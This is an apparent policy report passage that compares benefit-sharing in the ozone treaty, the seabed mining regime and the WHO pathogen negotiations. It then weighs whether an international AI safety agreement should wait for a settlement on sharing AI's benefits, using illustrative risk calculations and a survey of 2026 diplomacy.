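Supporters of benefit sharing often respond to the record on climate by pointing to the ozone layer, because rich countries paid a modest sum to protect it and every state eventually joined. Poorer countries have also asked for a share of the minerals on the deep seabed, and of the vaccines that companies develop from dangerous viruses. Those negotiations have taken much longer, and governments still haven't finished the one over vaccines.

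### Ozone: a fund, a grace period and a trade ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Two chemists warned of this in 1974, but most governments did not act until British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later the Montreal Protocol committed industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs.

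The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year ten extra years to comply and a loose promise of help. China and India refused to join on those terms. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, explains that both blamed rich countries, which had less than a quarter of the world's people and used 88% of its CFCs. China and India could also ruin the treaty. Growth in use by China, India, Indonesia and Brazil was on course to double the world's 1986 production, even if all four kept to the delayed timetable.

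In 1989 China proposed an international fund paid for entirely by industrial countries. Governments agreed to create a fund at a meeting in London in June 1990, with up to $240 million for the first three years. The United States would pay a quarter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990). China and India announced within a day of each other that they intended to join. The fund started at $160 million, with another $40 million to be added if China joined and $40 million more if India did. When China acceded in June 1991, the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) told members that the total now had to rise to $200 million, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991).

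The fund pays the extra cost of switching. If a factory needs $1 million of new equipment to make refrigerators without CFCs, the fund covers that $1 million but not the factory's other costs. A committee of seven donor and seven recipient countries approves the projects, and neither group can outvote the other. The fund opened in January 1991, eight years before developing countries faced their first binding target. By June it had received only $12.7 million, because donors were paying late.

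Members also agreed not to trade the listed chemicals with countries that stayed out. INFLIBNET's *Montreal Protocol, 1987*, an Indian teaching text, describes the ban as a way to compel them to join. Pfluger thinks money and the threat of sanctions worked together. Chinese refrigerator exporters needed foreign markets, so they had a reason to give up CFCs even without the fund's money. Small firms that made foam for Chinese customers had no such reason, and the fund paid them to switch. India was more reluctant. Two-thirds of its users were small or informal businesses that the government could not easily find, and some Indians called the treaty "green imperialism". India joined in June 1992, when it saw no better way to get the aid and avoid sanctions.

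The treaty had 57 members at the time of the London meeting and 71 a year later, and 13 of the newcomers were developing countries. But money doesn't explain every accession. Malaysia joined in November 1989, and Brazil and Chile joined in March 1990, according to LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. They may have expected a fund, since governments were already discussing one, but nobody had promised them any money.

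The 198 members have now together phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Donors had pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund by the end of 2025, and the fund had paid out $3.90 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. Pledges averaged about $147 million a year (calculated here).

Raising the money has become harder since 2016, when members extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These gases replaced CFCs in many products and don't harm ozone, but they warm the climate. An expert panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, as allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026) reports. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The previous three-year budget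 was $965 million.

### The deep seabed: a share of mining that never began

Potato-sized lumps of rock lie on the deep ocean floor, mostly four to six kilometres down. They contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, and in the 1960s companies hoped to mine them soon. No country owns that part of the seabed. In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed treating it as the common heritage of mankind. He thought an international agency could be earning about $6 billion a year from the seabed by 1975.

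Developing countries liked the idea because only a few industrial states had the technology to mine at such depths and could otherwise have taken the best sites for themselves. Zambia, Zaire and other countries that mined the same metals on land also feared that seabed mining would lower prices. The UN General Assembly endorsed Pardo's principle in 1970, and governments negotiated it from 1973 to 1982 as one part of a treaty on every use of the sea, from fishing to warships.

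The 1982 treaty created an International Seabed Authority with its own mining company, called the Enterprise. Anyone who wanted to mine had to propose two sites of equal value, and the Authority would keep one for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Miners had to sell the Enterprise their technology on commercial terms if it couldn't buy the equivalent elsewhere. They also had to accept production limits. Member states would lend half the cost of the Enterprise's first mine without interest and guarantee its loans for the other half.

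Miners would also pay the Authority, for the benefit of humanity as a whole. Under the simplest option, they would pay 5% of the value of their metals for ten years and 12% after that. A mine producing $500 million of metal a year would have paid $25 million a year at first, or about half a cent for each person alive in 1982 (calculated here).

President Reagan's administration rejected the deal because it objected to the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits, and a rule that might let other members change the mining terms without the US Senate's consent. In April 1982, 130 countries voted for the treaty and four, including the United States, voted against it. Britain and West Germany abstained and later declined to sign. The United States had already passed its own seabed mining law in 1980. Several allies did the same, and they agreed among themselves not to license overlapping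 sites.

Those countries gave up little by staying out. In 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would follow most of the treaty's other rules, including those on navigation, and would claim the 200-mile economic zone that the treaty allowed. The United States got much of what it wanted from the treaty without joining the seabed scheme.

Metal prices then fell, and no company started mining. By November 1993 the treaty had the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect a year later, but almost all came from developing countries. The Authority was about to open without most of the states that could pay for it or mine under it. In July 1994 governments adopted a second agreement that removed most of what the industrial states disliked, including the compulsory technology sales, the production limits, the fixed schedule of payments and the duty to finance the Enterprise. It also reserved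 a council seat for the largest economy, the United States, and let any three of the council's four big metal consumers block a decision.

No country voted against the 1994 agreement. Germany, Japan, France and Britain joined within three years, but the US Senate has never voted on the treaty. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the 1980 law, which bypasses the Authority. By then the Authority had signed about thirty exploration contracts but had no finished rules for commercial mining, and nobody had received a share of any mining revenue.

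The two sides are unlikely to have split for twelve years over a share worth half a cent per person. The industrial states cared more about control, and about the precedent of an international body that could tax companies and require them to sell their technology. Developing countries also cared about the principle, but by 1994 they could keep it only by giving up nearly all the terms that would have made it worth something.

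### Pathogens: virus samples in exchange for vaccines

Flu viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need recent samples. For decades, laboratories around the world sent samples free of charge to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), and companies used them to make vaccines. In early 2007 Indonesia announced that it had stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more people there than in any other country. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian sample without asking Indonesia, and Indonesia expected that it could not afford enough doses in a pandemic.

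Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, argued that a country owns the viruses found on its territory. Many public health experts replied that withholding samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians. But the threat worked because the strain spreading in Indonesia differed from those elsewhere, so WHO could not get the same virus from Vietnam.

Governments began negotiating a new arrangement that year, but they had not finished when a different flu caused a pandemic in 2009. Rich countries had already reserved most of the vaccine, and WHO eventually delivered about 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, many of them after the worst had passed. WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011, four years after Indonesia's announcement.

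Under the framework, countries are expected to share samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. A vaccine maker that receives them must sign a contract with WHO and choose two commitments from a list. For example, it might donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine and reserve another 10% at an affordable price. Companies that use the laboratory network also pay half its running costs, together contributing about $28 million a year. More than a dozen manufacturers have signed, but there has been no flu pandemic since 2011 to test whether they would deliver.

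The framework covers only flu, and its contracts cover physical samples. A company can now make some vaccines from a virus's genetic sequence, which anyone can copy once a laboratory has published it. Companies made vaccines this way during the COVID-19 pandemic, and rich countries again bought most of the early doses.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which members adopted on 20 May 2025, is meant to extend the bargain to other diseases. Under Article 12, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to about 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests it produces in a pandemic emergency. It would donate at least 10% of its production and provide the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices. If all the makers of 10 billion vaccine doses took part, WHO would get about 2 billion, at least half of them free (calculated here). Members left the rules for sharing pathogens and benefits to an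 annex so they could finish the rest of the agreement, and countries cannot sign it until members adopt the annex.

### Where the pathogen annex stands

Members missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex and gave themselves another year. Their ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) still gives May 2027 as the target. As of December 2026, three more rounds are due in January, February and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). The co-chairs reported significant progress on access and benefits.

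The main dispute is over when a company becomes obliged to share. The Africa Group wants countries to keep control of their samples and raw data, and users to accept binding terms before they get access. The European Union would link existing laboratories and databases and offer several kinds of access under common rules. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, finds that the two plans have much in common, including a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, identifiers that would trace each sample, and legally binding contracts.

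Countries disagree about what those contracts should contain. More than 80 countries proposed standard contracts in December 2025. The EU and other industrial countries warned that imposing full obligations at the earliest stage of research could slow it down, burden small companies and lead users to avoid the system. Some of them would rather set minimum requirements in the annex and let WHO negotiate the details with each manufacturer later.

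Poorer countries distrust that approach because rich countries would have their samples before anyone had agreed what poorer countries would get in return. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that the EU's chief negotiator criticised a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries in September, replied that "there is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to".

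Much of the basic text was also unsettled that month. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, lists disagreements over which pathogens the annex should cover, whether to exclude flu, and which laboratories and databases should take part. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, but WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, warned negotiators in November that the real deadline was the next pandemic. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, says it left WHO in January 2026, so the annex may not bind those companies even if members finish it.

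Other critics doubt that pathogens give poor countries much leverage. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, points out that a manufacturer can often get the same pathogen elsewhere and that proving which sample it used may be impractical. He would make sharing benefits a condition of selling the vaccine, because a company needs a government's approval to sell it. This looks more enforceable, but the governments with the largest markets, mostly rich ones, would have to impose the condition on their own suppliers.

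### Comparing the three on five points

The table splits the pathogen case in two because members have agreed on flu but not on other diseases.

| | Ozone fund, 1990 | Seabed scheme, 1982 | Flu framework, 2011 | Pandemic annex, unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Industrial countries, with the US paying a quarter | Mining companies and, for the first mine, member states | Companies that make flu vaccines, drugs and tests | Manufacturers not yet defined |
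| Size of the sum | Up to $240 million over three years | Uncertain, with early hopes of billions a year | About $28 million a year, plus a share of pandemic products | About a fifth of pandemic products |
| Could givers withhold the benefit? | Yes, from countries that stayed out | Hardly, because it was meant for all humanity | Partly | Partly |
| Was the benefit dangerous? | No | Very little | No, but the samples are | No, but the samples and some data are |
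| When did people expect harm? | Already under way | No harm to prevent | At an unknown date | At an unknown date |

Having few payers helped the ozone deal, because the United States and a handful of others could cover most of the bill. The seabed scheme also had few payers, since companies from fewer than ten countries had a realistic chance of mining in the 1980s. But their governments could refuse together as easily as they could have paid together. A small group of payers makes a bargain easier to reach only if its members want the agreement.

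The size of the sum probably mattered more. The first ozone budget came to at most $80 million a year. The climate promise of $100 billion a year is 1,250 times that, before allowing for inflation. The ozone fund also had a list of eligible costs, so donors could estimate what they would eventually owe. The seabed treaty set percentage payments for an industry that didn't exist, and some governments feared that its rules would serve as a model for others. The fifth of production discussed in the pandemic talks could be worth billions in a bad year, and it would be hardest to part with when voters at home were demanding the same vaccines.

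The clearest difference between the ozone treaty and the seabed scheme is that the ozone treaty's members could withhold its benefits. China would have lost both money and trade by staying out. The United States lost little by refusing the seabed terms, and developing countries had nothing else to withhold that it needed badly enough. In 2007 Indonesia had a virus that others needed, which got it a hearing and eventually led to a framework. Sequence data weakens this leverage, since a country can't take back a sequence that others have copied. Published model weights can't be taken back either, but advanced AI chips are easier to withhold.

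None of the three shared benefits was a weapon. Refrigerator technology and vaccines are among the safest technologies, yet some of the gases that the ozone fund helped to spread turned out to harm the climate, and the fund now pays to remove them. The pathogen case partly reverses the AI one, because the dangerous material comes from the countries asking for a share. Nuclear assistance is a better guide to the danger of sharing a technology that can make weapons.

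Urgency helped most when people could already see the harm. By 1990 the ozone hole was growing, and scientists warned that each year's delay could add five to ten years to the recovery. A pandemic might come next month or in thirty years, which gives each negotiator some reason to hold out for better terms. Even after the 2009 pandemic struck, governments took two more years to finish the flu framework. Delay over the seabed caused no visible harm to anyone.

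### What three cases can show

The three cases suggest that sharing works best when the benefit is limited and clearly defined, countries lose it by staying out, and both sides can already see the harm that sharing is meant to prevent. The ozone treaty met all these conditions, and large developing countries joined soon after the fund was agreed. Sharing worked worst in the seabed case, where industrial states had no urgent need for the agreement and saw the terms as a threat to their control.

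But the ozone treaty scores well on almost every row of the table, so the comparison cannot show which factor mattered. The trade ban and the fund arrived within about a year of each other, and China and India faced both. Pfluger calls side payments the dominant factor in their decisions, but concludes that other treaties are unlikely to repeat the same combination of circumstances. The table also leaves out an important circumstance, which is that DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, expected to sell the replacements when it announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. An AI developer asked to stop training its most advanced models would have no comparable substitute to sell.

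Hindsight also affects the ratings. In 1982 many people believed seabed mining would soon be worth billions and might have called the scheme a large prize worth fighting over, but today it looks like a quarrel about nothing. The flu framework looks like a success mostly because companies signed its contracts, and a severe pandemic could change that judgement within weeks if governments blocked vaccine exports.

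## Whether an AI safety agreement should wait for a settlement on benefits

The WHO Pandemic Agreement is still on hold until countries agree on its annex about sharing pathogens and benefits. Countries negotiating limits on dangerous AI could also delay an agreement until they settle how to divide the benefits of AI, or they could sign a safety agreement early and leave benefits for later. An early agreement would reduce the danger sooner, but one that included a fair division of benefits might attract more states and give them more reason to keep it.

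### How long a delay could be worth

Suppose an agreement that holds reduces the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points every month, and one that fails doesn't reduce it. Governments could sign an early version today that has a 50% chance of holding, or negotiate a fairer version that has a 70% chance. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

If AI stays dangerous for ten years, the early version removes 6 percentage points of risk on average. The fairer version would remove 8.4 if governments could sign it on the same day, but each month of delay costs 0.07. After about 34 months its advantage is gone. If the danger lasts only two years, the advantage runs out after about 7 months. In general, the longest delay worth accepting is

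T × (1 − p_early / p_fair)

where T is how long the danger lasts and the two p's are the chances that each version holds.

The 0.1 points cancel out, so people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how long to wait. They would need to agree on how long the danger will last and how much fairness improves an agreement's chances. The table keeps the early version at 50% and varies the other two numbers.

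| How long the danger lasts | Fairer version has a 55% chance | 70% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 2 months | 7 months | 11 months |
| Five years | 5 months | 17 months | 27 months |
| Ten years | 11 months | 34 months | 53 months |

The flu framework took about four years to negotiate, and a delay that long would be worthwhile only in the case with a ten-year danger and a 90% chance. Countries agreed on the ozone fund about a year after China proposed it, and a delay that long would be worthwhile in about half of the cases.

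The calculation assumes that the danger is the same every month. If it instead grew steadily from zero, an early start would achieve less, and the ten-year case would justify a delay of about 64 months instead of 34. Some evidence suggests that the danger is growing. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a UN scientific panel's finding that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size roughly every four to seven months, while methods of controlling the agents lag behind. But at that pace, even a 34-month delay would leave time for at least four doublings, and an agreement might be much harder to negotiate by then.

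### Safety first, with benefits for later joiners

Governments could also sign the early version now and replace it with the fairer one later. In the ten-year example, replacing it after two years removes 7.9 points of risk, compared with 6.7 for waiting two years to sign the fairer version, because the early version gives some protection in the meantime.

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose that a core group of states adopt safety rules first and that the rules eventually apply to everyone. States that joined later could receive benefits for doing so.

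The main objection to signing first is that the states waiting for benefits may never receive them. Once the safety rules work, the leading states have what they wanted, and everyone else has less to bargain with. Small island states waited 31 years for a climate fund, and the non-nuclear states are still waiting for disarmament. If the benefits never came and the early version continued, it would remove 6 points, less than waiting would have. Signing first is therefore better only if the fairer version has at least a 38% chance of following. If disappointed states left and cut the agreement's chance of holding to 30%, that threshold would rise to 69% (both thresholds are this report's calculations).

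One way to protect poorer members is to write an amount and a date into the first agreement and make the limits lapse if the money hasn't arrived. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a fixed time limit after which the members would vote on an extension. Finke is concerned with when it would be safe to relax the limits, but such a vote could also protect poorer members. However, carrying out a threat to let the limits lapse would endanger those members too. A government that fears an AI disaster may vote to extend the limits even though it is still unpaid, and the leading states would know this.

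### A framework treaty with protocols

Cass-Beggs and colleagues would start with a short treaty that commits its members to three aims: sharing AI's benefits, reducing its global risks, and making legitimate decisions about its future. Separate agreements called protocols would then fill in the details, so negotiators could agree on limits on dangerous AI without first agreeing on how to divide the benefits.

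Under one proposal, countries would adopt a safety protocol as soon as possible. In one version of the protocol, low-risk AI would need no international rules and riskier systems would need a licence. Only an international joint laboratory could build very risky systems, and nobody could build the most dangerous ones until adequate safeguards existed. The joint laboratory would give its members some shared control of the technology, which a country afraid of a rival's lead might value more than money.

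Negotiators of a framework treaty must still decide whether one protocol can take effect without the others. The pandemic negotiators tied theirs together, which preserved poorer countries' leverage but has held up the whole agreement. If AI negotiators kept the protocols separate, rich countries could join the safety protocol and never finish negotiating the one on benefits. Governments might also join only the protocol that suited them, unless they had to join the safety protocol to receive benefits.

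### A formula agreed before anyone has won

Cass-Beggs and colleagues expect governments and companies to more readily accept and honour promises to share the gains if they make them before the gains arrive. The windfall clause relies on the same idea. A country that doesn't know whether it will win or lose has a reason to choose terms it could accept in either case.

But countries already know a good deal about their chances. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Suppose the two countries' chances of winning a prize worth 100 match those shares, so that the United States is five times as likely to win. If the winner promises the loser 20, the United States' expected gain falls from 83 to 70, while China's rises from 17 to 30. The United States would come out ahead only if the promise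 made the race much safer. If racing carried a 25% risk of a disaster that left both with nothing, the promise would have to cut that risk to below about 11% (calculated here). Most other countries know they won't win, so uncertainty about who will win gives the leaders no reason to share with them.

A formula for sharing benefits also has to last long enough to matter. A review after five years would give governments less reason to hold out for good terms at the start. But by then everyone might know who was winning, and the winner could use the review to reduce its payments.

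### Payments that begin during the talks

Rich countries could start paying for internet connections, health tools and training while the talks continue. The ozone fund paid for projects years before developing countries had to meet any binding target. Poor countries keep the benefits of early payments even if rich countries later break a promise, and those payments make further promises easier to believe.

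The objection to early payments is that a government could take the money and then refuse to sign, or might have less reason to hurry. If a country received $5 million a month during the talks and $6 million after signing, each month of delay would cost it only $1 million. Donors could set an end date for the early payments, but they may find it hard to cut off a clinic that depends on the money. Smaller early payments would reduce this problem but would also be less convincing as proof of good faith.

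### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

In 2026 governments and companies mostly discussed safety and benefit sharing in separate places.

| Initiative | Safety duties | Benefit sharing |
|---|---|---|
| AI summit in India, February (American position) | None | Exports, but no sharing |
| UN dialogue, July | Discussed, but no duties for developers | A common aim, with no amounts |
| White House accord, September | Voluntary controls and audits | None |
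| US–China dialogue, from September | Incident warnings and talks on testing | Benefits discussed, but no sharing announced |
| Dario Amodei's call to pace AI, September | Outside evaluators and a coordinated pace | None |

At the summit in India, the American delegation promoted exports of American AI to allies and announced "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Buying an American system may well help a country, but it is ordinary trade.

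The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought nearly 170 states to Geneva in July. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. According to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a summary from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), the co-chairs found growing agreement on AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and child protection, and the need for cooperation. They called for sustained investment in poorer countries.

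*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three academics, argues that access to AI is the theme most likely to produce commitments at the UN. It found that participants said very little in their statements about a forum to keep AI from threatening peace or security. The UN dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) says that including every country makes the process legitimate but also makes agreement harder.

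Companies made the most specific safety promises. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, each of the six signatories agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. None of the four commitments concerns who gets the gains from AI.

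The United States and China had held no official AI dialogue since May 2024 (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). In September the two governments held a first session on AI's risks and benefits during trade talks and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

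Bessent said that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. The announced agenda contains no transfer of benefits between the two countries or to anyone else. A Chinese spokesman, asked whether the dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, said the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

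Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for international pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. These steps do not include sharing the gains from AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the pace needed managing, the news agency ANI reported.

China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization leans toward sharing benefits. In July, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it, and China presents it as help for countries that want to build their own AI. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought it offered few clear commitments, and noted that it had no Western members and few African ones.

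Disputes over how to share AI's benefits are not currently holding up a safety agreement. A more immediate obstacle is that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Until the leading states are willing to sign an early agreement, negotiating over benefits does not delay one, and governments could use the time to settle terms that would otherwise hold up a safety agreement later.

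### Whether the leading states need everyone else

A first agreement could probably work with very few members. The United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. A few other places matter because they make advanced chips or the machines used to make them. Persuading these countries may take large concessions, but it doesn't require a settlement with nearly 200 governments.

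The agreement would need more members to last. Finke imagines a pact among China and the NATO countries, with some weaker AI states outside. An outsider might buy enough chips to catch up, and the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. Finke therefore recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice so they can respond in time. But a short notice period makes it easier for a member to leave for bad reasons.

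Scher and colleagues expect other countries to catch up in perhaps a couple of years if the United States and China are the only countries to stop. In the ten-year example, an early agreement that worked for only two years would remove 1.2 points of risk instead of 6 (this report's calculation). So the leading states could sign without the others, but they would then have roughly two years to bring in any country that could catch up.

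That deadline helps countries with money, engineers and access to chips, but not those too weak to build frontier AI. The UN's AI Advisory Body argues more broadly that rules must be global to prevent a race to the bottom and detect incidents that cross borders. This is a better argument for including poor countries in reporting and monitoring than for paying them large sums.

People in the excluded countries would still gain from an agreement that prevented a disaster, without having to accept any limits. But if the leading states slowed AI development, everyone would wait longer for any medicines it might produce, while the leaders would keep the income from the systems they had already built. The leaders would also decide alone how much risk the rest of the world should bear.

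Outsiders would lose more if the pact restricted trade. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would not sell AI chips to outsiders, and a country could lose part of its technology industry under rules it had no say in. Many governments already worry about being cut off. Tanner and colleagues report that after the American government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many of the countries in Pax Silica, an American-led supply chain initiative, sought reassurance that they would keep access to American models. A first agreement could reduce these losses by guaranteeing outsiders continued use of older AI systems.
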